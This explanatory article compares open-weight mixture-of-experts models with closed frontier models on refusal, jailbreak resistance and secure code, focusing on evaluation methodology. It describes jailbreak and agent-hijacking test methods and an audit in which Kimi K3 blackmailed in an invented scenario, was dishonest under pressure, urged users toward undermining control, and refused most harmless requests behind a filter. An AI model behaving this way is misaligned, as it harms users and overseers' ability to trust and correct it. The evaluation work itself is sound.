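# Open-weight mixture-of-experts models and closed frontier models: comparing refusal, jailbreak resistance and secure code

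## Mixture-of-experts models, open weights and safeguards

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which each layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or a piece of a word). A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. Most of the strongest downloadable models are MoE models, from Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2026. Evaluators have compared such models with the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which outsiders can use only through a service. Several found the downloadable models easier to misuse, while others found no difference or found the closed models easier to misuse.

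The phrase "open-weight MoE model" combines two separate properties. MoE is a type of network architecture, and "open-weight" means that the developer has released the trained weights. Google has built closed MoE models and has also released the weights of dense ones, so a difference in safety between an open-weight MoE model and a closed model need not come from the MoE architecture.

### How an MoE layer works

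A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward block of a dense model with several that have different weights, and a small learned function, the router, picks which of them to run. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a version simple enough to follow by hand.

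The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, $x$ (4,096 of them in Mixtral). The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_g$, which yields one score for each of the $n$ experts. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and replaces the rest with minus infinity. A softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the surviving scores become positive weights that add up to 1 and the discarded ones become exactly 0. Each chosen expert processes $x$, and the layer sums their outputs in proportion to the weights:

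$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \operatorname{Softmax}(\operatorname{TopK}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The design saves computing power by not running experts with weight 0, which add nothing to the sum.

Mixtral has $n = 8$ and $k = 2$. Suppose that for one token the eight scores are 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.6, −0.4, 1.0, 0.2 and −2.0. The router selects the second and sixth experts, which have the highest scores. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their weights are $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the second expert's output plus 0.27 times the sixth's. The weights depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5.0 and 4.0 would give the same weights. The process repeats through all 32 layers, each with its own router and eight experts. The next token may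 go to different experts.

Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because the experts share the rest of the model. The total follows from the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues give. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters, so eight experts in each of 32 layers hold 45.1 billion. The shared components (the attention blocks, vocabulary tables and routers) add about 1.6 billion, of which the routers hold only about one million. The sum is 46.7 billion, which matches the figure in Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), the post that launched the model. Each token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters across all layers, plus the shared 1.6 billion, for a total of 12.9 billion.

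Running Mixtral takes computing power in proportion to its 13 billion active parameters, but memory in proportion to its 47 billion total parameters. For recent models, memory is the obstacle. Digital Trends, in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary PC can handle, and expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Many people will therefore use the model through a provider without ever downloading it.

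Jiang and colleagues recorded which experts Mixtral's router chose for different kinds of text and found no obvious pattern by topic, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist in a subject such as chemistry or law. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style manuscripts in LaTeX were spread over the experts in much the same way, and only a synthetic set of mathematics problems differed, marginally. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. Indentation in code went to the same experts each time, at least in the first and last layers, and neighbouring tokens shared a first-choice expert more often than chance allows (24 to 28% of the time in a middle layer, against 12.5% for random assignment). The analysis was small and concerned subject matter, so it leaves open whether harmful requests take a distinctive route. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under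 Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) addresses that question.

Newer MoE models use many more, smaller experts. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, has 384 experts in an MoE layer. Its router selects 8 of them for each token, and a shared expert also processes every token. The router chooses among roughly $10^{16}$ possible sets of eight in each MoE layer, compared with 28 possible pairs in Mixtral. If tokens spread evenly, each Mixtral expert handles a quarter of them, while each of Kimi K2.5's routed experts handles about 2%. Researchers can map Mixtral's routing more or less completely, which is one reason such an old model still appears in studies of MoE safety. Findings about its eight large experts may not hold for 384 small ones with a shared expert.

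### Open and closed release

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The Indian Express, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, contrasts Kimi K3 with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights secret, so outsiders cannot inspect the models or run them on their own machines.

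Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. Digital Trends notes that Moonshot has not published all of Kimi K3's training data or every part of the training process. The licence also requires any business that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Mixtral was released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no such condition. These terms matter a good deal to companies but less for misuse, because people willing to break a licence can ignore it, and the developer has no technical way to recall weights that others have already copied.

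An evaluator who downloads a model also doesn't learn much about how the developer trained it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found an average of about 40 points out of 100. Developers of open models scored higher on the whole than developers of closed ones, but they varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. If an open-weight model refuses too little, an evaluator can inspect every parameter and still not know whether its developer tried to train refusal and failed, or hardly tried.

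Closed models can also be MoE models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a short technical summary, called a model card, with each release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes that closed model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, where "sparse" means that only some parameters work on each token. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) refers back to Gemini 3 Flash. Google now has newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. Still, one documented case is enough to show that MoE models are not always open. If Kimi K3 turned out to be easier to misuse than Gemini 3 Pro, the MoE design alone could not explain the difference, because both models use it. Several other developers of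 closed models do not disclose their designs, so in a comparison with one of their models, the closed model's architecture is unknown.

Open-weight models can also be dense. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of open-weight Google models of up to 31 billion parameters that includes both designs. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the machine-learning writer Raschka compares two of them: a dense model with 31 billion parameters and an MoE model, 26B-A4B, with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active. Because both are open and come from the same developer and generation, comparing them is a far better way to look for an effect of the MoE design than comparing Kimi with Claude, Anthropic's closed model. However, the dense model uses several times as much computation per token, which might also cause a difference in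 safety.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights. A system-level safeguard is protection outside the weights, such as a classifier that screens prompts and responses, or monitoring that detects accounts with a pattern of abuse. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which are model-level, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", which are system-level.

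A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model-level safeguards. A careful company that builds a product on the model will add its own filters, but a person who wants to use the model for harm has no reason to. Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it (train it further on new data), which can change its refusal behaviour.

The same weights can therefore come with different protection. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own hosted service earlier in July 2026 and published the weights on the 27th. A test of the hosted version measures the weights together with any safeguards Moonshot has added, while a test of the downloaded copy measures the weights alone. Even an instruction that the operator places before every conversation can make a difference. Mistral AI suggested one for applications that needed strong moderation and warned that Mixtral would otherwise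 "just follow whatever instructions are given". Outsiders can test a closed model only as part of the whole service, so when Gemini declines a request, they may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request.

A safety gap, the difference in safety between an open-weight and a closed model, is therefore well defined only for a stated safety measure and a stated configuration. For example, the claim "Kimi is less safe than Gemini" might be based on comparing Kimi's weights, run without added safeguards, with a Gemini service that has them. The claim could then accurately describe what a malicious user can obtain, but it would be weak evidence of which company trained its model better.

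### Refusal, jailbreak resistance and secure code

Evaluators measure refusal, jailbreak resistance and code security separately. The compliance rate is the share of plainly stated harmful requests that a model fulfils. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils when the evaluator uses a jailbreak, an input written to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse. The secure-pass rate is the share of harmless coding tasks for which the generated program both works and passes security tests. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others.

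Gemini 3 Pro illustrates how a model can refuse appropriately on standard tests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's model card reports that it did better overall than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the company's automated safety evaluations, while unjustified refusals stayed low. Developers track unjustified refusals because a model that declined every request would have a perfect compliance rate but be useless. The card also lists jailbreak vulnerability as one of the model's two main risks, improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem. Google DeepMind only summarises its own findings and gives no attack success rate, so readers cannot tell how large the weakness is. The card does show that the company does not treat good results on its standard evaluations as sufficient evidence of resistance to attack.

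According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral says that its newest large model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest value measured among open models. All the test values come from Mistral, which also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The 96.6% figure measures only how often the model refuses to help attackers, not whether it leaves security holes in the ordinary software it writes.

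A model that reliably refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks can still write insecure code. Suppose a programmer asks for a login page that looks up each visitor's name in a database. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. The model writes a page that works but pastes whatever the visitor types straight into the database command. This well-known flaw, called SQL injection, lets a visitor enter a command of their own instead of a name, which can harm the programmer and the site's other visitors.

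Conversely, a model with no safety training, which would write a fraudulent email for anyone who asked, might still handle the database correctly every time because it learned from well-written code. If evaluators averaged the scores for refusal, jailbreak resistance and secure code into one safety score, this model would rank well below the earlier one, which does well on the first two but writes insecure login pages. A company that chose its coding assistant by that ranking would get the model that writes less secure code.

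### Open-weight MoE releases, 2023 to 2026

Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B on 11 December 2023. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, and Gemma 4, which includes both dense and MoE models, came out in April. Also in 2026, DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token.

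Mistral Large 4 became available as a preview on 6 October 2026, and Mistral published its weights on 29 October. According to news.at, it has about one trillion parameters, about 52 billion of them active, and 128 experts, with 4 selected for each token and 1 shared. It uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, compared with more than a quarter for Mixtral and less than 4% for Kimi K3. The most recent Kimi release is Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship multimodal model. On 5 November, TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that Moonshot had published the model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

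## Setting up a fair comparison of a downloaded model and a hosted one

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good guide for planning such a comparison because its appendix describes how the evaluators ran each model and, in most cases, why they chose that setup. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it compared GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

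### Which safeguards to leave on

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards disabled, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model could have done. For its safeguard tests, it used GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models with those safeguards on, as the public gets them. In both sets of tests, the open-weight models ran from downloaded weights with nothing added. Every model kept the refusal behaviour its developer had trained into it.

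An evaluator can pair the two kinds of model in at least three ways, and each pairing answers a different question.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, nothing added | Public service, safeguards on | How much help can a person with bad intentions get from each? |
| Downloaded weights, nothing added | Service with system-level safeguards off | How do the two sets of weights behave on their own? |
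| Developer's own service | Public service, safeguards on | What does an ordinary customer of each company meet? |

CAISI's safeguard tests use the pairing in the top row. Comparing a bare model with a protected one may look unfair, but it reflects a real difference in protection against misuse. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) that the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, restrict access and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently gives up these options for that model.

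If anything, this comparison makes the open-weight model look safer than it is. CAISI tested only prompts, but someone who has the weights can also modify them to remove the refusal behaviour. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

The pairing in the middle row is the right one for judging refusal training or looking for an effect of the MoE design. CAISI used it only to measure capability, so CAISI's safeguard results can't separate the effects of Anthropic's refusal training from those of its filters. Only the developer can switch off a closed model's filters, so most outsiders can't use this pairing and can't make claims about how the closed weights behave alone.

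### Own servers or the developer's service

CAISI accessed the closed models through their developers' cloud services. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service or any other host. It warned that tests of GLM-5.2 through those services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

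An evaluator that runs a downloaded model on its own servers knows that no hidden filter sits between the prompt and the weights. As UK AISI notes, providers also can't change or retire a model that people have already downloaded, so another team can repeat the test on identical weights a year later. However, running a model the size of Kimi K3 is expensive, and a configuration mistake can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against such mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. CAISI (2026) did much the same in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using one benchmark.

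Testing through the developer's service is better for measuring what customers experience, and sometimes it is the only option. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the two institutes to a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark.

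### Precision, reasoning mode and system prompt

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format, FP8, instead of the 16-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to users. An evaluator measuring the model's best performance would choose 16 bits. Evaluators have little choice to make with Kimi K3, because its official weights already use a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes.

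CAISI also used the reproduced scores to check that the rounding had not significantly harmed GLM-5.2. But both benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, and rounding could change whether the model refuses a borderline request without affecting either. It would therefore help to run some of the harmful requests at both precisions when evaluating safeguards.

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off. CAISI set GLM-5.2 to maximum reasoning, which suits a capability test. The effect on refusal is hard to predict, because reasoning can help a model recognise that a request is harmful but can also help it work out the answer. If users can choose either mode, the evaluator should test both.

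CAISI used the developer's recommended system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model) and other settings. Small changes in wording can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a short prompt from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer. People who run a downloaded model can delete a safety instruction, such as the one Mistral suggested for Mixtral, but users of a closed service can't delete the developer's instructions. A misuse test should therefore include the open-weight model without any safety prompt.

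*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, says that grading must be the same for every model. The settings for producing answers may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. However, the guide doesn't cover safeguard testing, and this rule is harder to apply there. In a misuse test, the "best" settings are those under which a model helps an attacker most, and no developer publishes recommended settings for that.

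### Two configurations of Kimi K3

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested one model in two configurations and got very different results. Anzen Research, which describes its work as independent safety audits, published the report on 10 August. Configuration A was Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. Configuration B was the official weights on another company's servers (Together), with reasoning off and no filter.

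Given the chance to blackmail someone in an invented scenario, Kimi K3 did so in 4% of runs under A and in 22% or 26% under B, depending on the grader. On a test of honesty under pressure, it scored 0.94 under A and 0.51 under B. In the part of a persuasion test that covers undermining control, it tried to persuade the user in 7% of cases under A and 95% under B. It refused 70% of harmless requests under A and 4% under B.

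Chance can't explain the difference in blackmail. With 100 runs in each configuration, the 95% confidence interval is 1 to 10% for A and about 14 to 31% for B, even using the lower of B's two figures. The cause is unclear because the host, the reasoning mode and the filter all changed together. The audit's discussion attributes the change in refusals to the filter and the changes in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning mode, but the design can't separate their effects.

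A third configuration, with the weights hosted by Together and reasoning switched on, would have shown the effect of reasoning alone when compared with B, and the combined effect of Moonshot's hosting and filter when compared with A. To separate the effect of hosting from that of the filter, an auditor would need Moonshot to switch the filter off.

The refusals of harmless requests are the best evidence of a filter. Most of them were empty responses, whereas a model that has learned to refuse usually returns some text. But a model can also return nothing if it uses up its output limit while reasoning, and reasoning was on only in configuration A. An evaluator should count empty responses separately from refusals.

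This is a small audit by one author. Its strengths are that Agarwal published logs, gave exact confidence intervals and checked one of the automated measures by hand. But its "Limitations" section is blank, and Agarwal says that all the logs are public, then acknowledges that the question-by-question logs for Kimi K3's two knowledge tests are missing from the public collection. Four days before publication, Moonshot received an invitation to respond, but it had not yet replied. The audit provides good evidence that Kimi K3's results depend heavily on configuration, but only weak evidence about the reasons.

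OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use after the audit sent biology test questions and answers through OpenAI's models. Agarwal found no sign that the revocation had affected the completed runs. Anyone who plans to test dangerous knowledge through a commercial account should get permission first.

### Who grades the answers

CAISI used language models to judge whether each response fully complied with the request. It separately counted the relevant keywords in each response, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer could count as a failure of the safeguards.

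Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why with a short formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the evaluator can expect to report is

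$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed against each of two models exactly half the time, and the grader labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, but its errors differ between the models. For the first model, it detects 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is $0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 0.60. The evaluator would report a gap of 14 percentage points between two equally safe models.

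Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Companies train their models to decline in different styles, so comparisons between companies' models are especially prone to such errors.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the grader's errors separately for each model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives no such error rates. Agarwal hand-coded 100 transcripts for whether Kimi K3 stated that it was being tested. One automated grader agreed with the hand coding in 93 cases and the other in 73. Because Agarwal coded all 100 as "yes", the check could measure only how often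 the graders missed such statements, not how often they reported one that wasn't there.

The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study. Only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The study's scoring method would count answers to even those two against a model.

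### What thirty requests can show

CAISI's cyber safeguard test has 30 requests. Suppose that a model refuses all of them. If its true compliance rate is $p$, the chance of 30 refusals in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A model that refuses all 30 harmful requests in a test could still comply with nearly one in ten overall, at the usual 95% confidence. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. Agarwal gives an upper limit of 3.6% for 0 cases in 100, using a slightly stricter, two-sided convention that gives 11.6% for 30 requests. Under the one-sided convention used for the first figure, a model would have to refuse all of 299 requests to bring the limit below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of those that matter, which a hand-written set rarely is.

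Differences between models are harder still to establish. If both models receive the same 30 requests, only those that one model refuses and the other answers help show which is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of these requests would be equally likely to count against either one, like a coin toss. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is $2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 6%, and for six tosses it is about 3%. So if the closed model refuses all 30 requests, the open-weight model must comply with at least six of them, or 20%, for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. A result of "no significant difference" in a test this small doesn't show that the models are equally safe. NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) presents more elaborate statistical models and says that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, but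 they can't make up for having too few requests.

Repeated attempts change the numbers in the attacker's favour. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time on each independent attempt works at least once in 30 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

That result depends on the attempts being independent. If the jailbreak instead always works on 5% of the requests and never on the others, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 30. An evaluator therefore can't work out the risk from repeated attempts using only the average success rate for single attempts, and has to run the repeats to measure it.

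Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a grader wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, 50 attempts per request would produce a reported success on about 39.5% of requests even if no attack had worked.

Reporting only the best of several attacks can be similarly misleading. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. If 30 jailbreaks each worked on 10% of requests, independently of one another, the best of them would more often than not succeed on at least seven of 30 test requests (23%) by luck alone. Choosing the attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another avoids this problem. CAISI did this in its tests of agent hijacking, where attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that a model handles, but its description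 of the jailbreak test mentions no separate set.

### Attack success rates from different papers

An open-weight model's ASR from one paper and a closed model's from another often measure different things, so subtracting one from the other can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The paper had picked the best of 392 responses per request for its own attack but generated only one response per request for the older attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier large study had scored 88% on that model, with a different grader.

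Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on the same three small open-weight models with the same 50 requests, and graded the results in three ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language had an average attack success rate of 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Of 50 responses the researchers examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

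The number of attempts also affected the results. Under the original rules, one attack beat another by 64% to 32%, but it lost by 16% to 66% after the researchers changed how many attempts each attack could make and how it organised them. In a further experiment, they sent each request to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times. A single attempt had produced no successes under any of the graders. With 100 attempts, every request was a success by the keyword check, half were by the language model's grading, and about 42% were by one researcher's informal reading.

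Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models under all three graders, but its margin over Llama 2 varied widely by grader. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna's ASR exceeded Llama 2's by 42 percentage points under the keyword check, 37 under the language model and only 13 under the third grader, a trained classifier.

The study is small, and its researchers don't claim statistical significance. Nobody had validated their language-model grader for this task, and the same model had helped construct some of the attacks. The percentages may well not carry over to Kimi K3 or Claude. But the study only has to show that changing the procedure can move the same model's ASR by tens of points, and a few clear cases are enough for that.

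Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the strongest single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions of the same attack succeed. Two models with equal scores against the strongest version could therefore differ in how many requests succeed across all versions. Anyone comparing the safety of two models should test both with the same procedure, and treat a difference calculated from separate papers as a guess.

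### What a published comparison should state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to repeat a jailbreak test. For a comparison of an open-weight model with a closed one, readers need at least the following:

- the question that the comparison is meant to answer, and whether the evaluators chose the tests before they saw any results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro
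- the exact version of each model, the date of the test, who hosted the model, and the numerical precision where the evaluators know it
- the system-level safeguards in place, including any that the evaluators could not see or control
- the reasoning mode, system prompt and output limit
- the number and source of the requests, and what counted as compliance
- the number of attempts per request, the rule for stopping, and whether the evaluators chose the reported attack on the same requests
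- the result for unaltered requests with the same number of attempts
- the grader, its instructions, and its errors against human judgement for each model
- the raw counts with confidence intervals, and a separate count of empty or failed responses

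## Measuring refusal of harmful requests

To measure a model's compliance rate, evaluators have to choose harmful requests, sort them by type of harm, decide what counts as fulfilling one, and pick a grader. These choices greatly affect the result. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in one of CAISI's cyber tests and none of the tasks in another.

### Choosing and grading the requests

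The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test suite used by Reflection, the model's developer, that covers 15 categories of harm, including fraud, self-harm, violence and cyberattacks. People wrote all the conversations for the tests that don't involve agents. The requests in these conversations fall into four levels: clearly harmless requests, gray-area requests that the model should answer with some care, harmful requests with an ambiguous or innocent-looking purpose, and clearly harmful requests.

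Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, can illustrate the four levels. A question about how banks detect such emails is clearly harmless. A request to explain to office staff why the emails fool people is a gray area. A request for a convincing fake bank message "for a training exercise" could come from a trainer or a thief. A request for the same message in order to rob a neighbour is clearly malicious.

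A set with all four levels can catch both a model that helps too readily and one that refuses too much. But someone has to decide which requests are gray areas and which are disguised harm. Reflection follows its own safety policies, and another company might reasonably allow the training email. If an evaluator judged that company's model by Reflection's policies, part of the measured safety gap would come from the difference in policy.

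Evaluators can avoid this problem by using only requests that are obviously harmful. CAISI gave each of its 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks have both good and bad uses. The research organisation FAR.AI also checked its requests with the models themselves. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it asked four closed models whether a responsible assistant should refuse each of 360 requests about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The models judged the request harmful in all but one of 1,440 judgements. The exception was a request about explosives that xAI's Grok 4.5 did not flag.

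This check is useful because a model that labels a request harmful and then fulfils it must have recognised the harm. (FAR.AI also counted blocked requests as harmful, but a filter may have blocked them before the model classified them.) But near-total agreement means the set has hardly any borderline requests, so a good score can't show how a model handles them.

The grading rule matters as much as the requests. Suppose one model refuses five of ten requests and answers the other five completely, while a second gives a vague, partial answer to all ten. If any answer counts as compliance, the compliance rates are 50% and 100%. If only a complete answer counts, they are 50% and 0%, and the ranking reverses. A scale with several steps can separate partial answers from both refusals and complete answers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which assembles tests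 for the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, includes a cyber test called CySecBench that rates answers from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, need a different measure because a model can refuse at any point, possibly after doing most of the harm. CAISI counted the messages a model completed before it or its filters stopped the work, up to 300.

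### Mixtral and the tests of 2024

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes early test sets such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct as measuring harmful behaviour in general. Later ones, such as JailbreakBench and SALAD, divided it into increasingly fine categories. AIR-Bench 2024 used many adversarial prompts to cover several kinds of risk.

Mixtral, which dates from the same period, had little built-in refusal by Mistral AI's own account, so comparisons with GPT-4 or Claude set it against models whose developers had put much more work into refusal training. Mixtral's scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, HELM Safety and other 2024 suites are now of historical interest and can't show how Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 behaves.

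The older style of test has also become too easy to distinguish between current models. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and other institutions, found that most of the 2026 models it covers do well on refusal tests such as StrongREJECT. GPT-5.2 had the highest average safe rate across several standard safety benchmarks, at 91.59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. Newer suites therefore add specialist subjects, ambiguous requests and agent tasks.

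### Plain requests in 2026

Tong and colleagues, most of them at research institutes in Beijing, tested 22 open-weight and closed models, though they did not run every test on every model. Three of their tests used no jailbreak and measured how often a model did something it should have refused. The first used general harmful requests, the second risky science questions, and the third dangerous instructions for a robot. The table shows the percentage of cases the researchers counted as failures.

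| Model | Type | General requests | Science questions | Robot instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 0.00 | 24.77 | 69.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | closed | 3.33 | 24.39 | 11.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight MoE | 0.33 | 23.94 | 58.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | open-weight MoE | 11.67 | 23.89 | 65.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight MoE | 0.33 | 26.69 | 57.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight dense | 0.00 | 25.64 | 56.98 |

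The general requests fall into six categories: privacy, illegal activity, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content, including the protection of minors. Almost all the category scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 requests per category and 300 in total. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each fulfilled one request, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 2.00%, fulfilled six.

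The difference between Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to show that Kimi is safer. Kimi failed on one request, about privacy, and Claude failed on six, none of them about privacy, so the two models differed on seven requests. If they were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The results do count against the idea that open-weight MoE models generally lack refusal training, since two of the best known refuse nearly all plain requests like these. The closed Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a failure rate of 2.33%, did no better than those two.

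DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is the exception, fulfilling about 35 of the 300 requests. Tong and colleagues describe it as a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning, with the same architecture and number of parameters, and they suggest that the pursuit of reasoning ability weakened its safety training. Comparing two models isn't enough to establish that explanation, but the MoE design can't account for the difference between 0.33% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11.67% for Speciale, because both models share it.

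The averages also don't show differences between categories. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fulfilled 3.33% of requests on average. It fulfilled none about illegal activity, misinformation or physical and psychological harm, but 8% of those about privacy and 10% of those about sexual content and minors. For a company building a service for teenagers, the last figure would be more useful than the average.

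The science results are harder to interpret. On questions about biology, chemistry, pharmacy and other subjects, all 13 models with published scores had failure rates between 23% and 29%. Tong and colleagues conclude that ordinary scientific questions can act as accidental jailbreaks. A simpler explanation is that many of the questions are harmless enough to answer, or that the grader counted harmless answers as failures. Speciale did far worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the general requests but slightly better on the science questions, which is odd if both tests measure refusal. On the pharmacy questions, five of the 13 models had exactly the same failure rate, 58.5%. Scores this uniform probably depend more on the questions than on the models.

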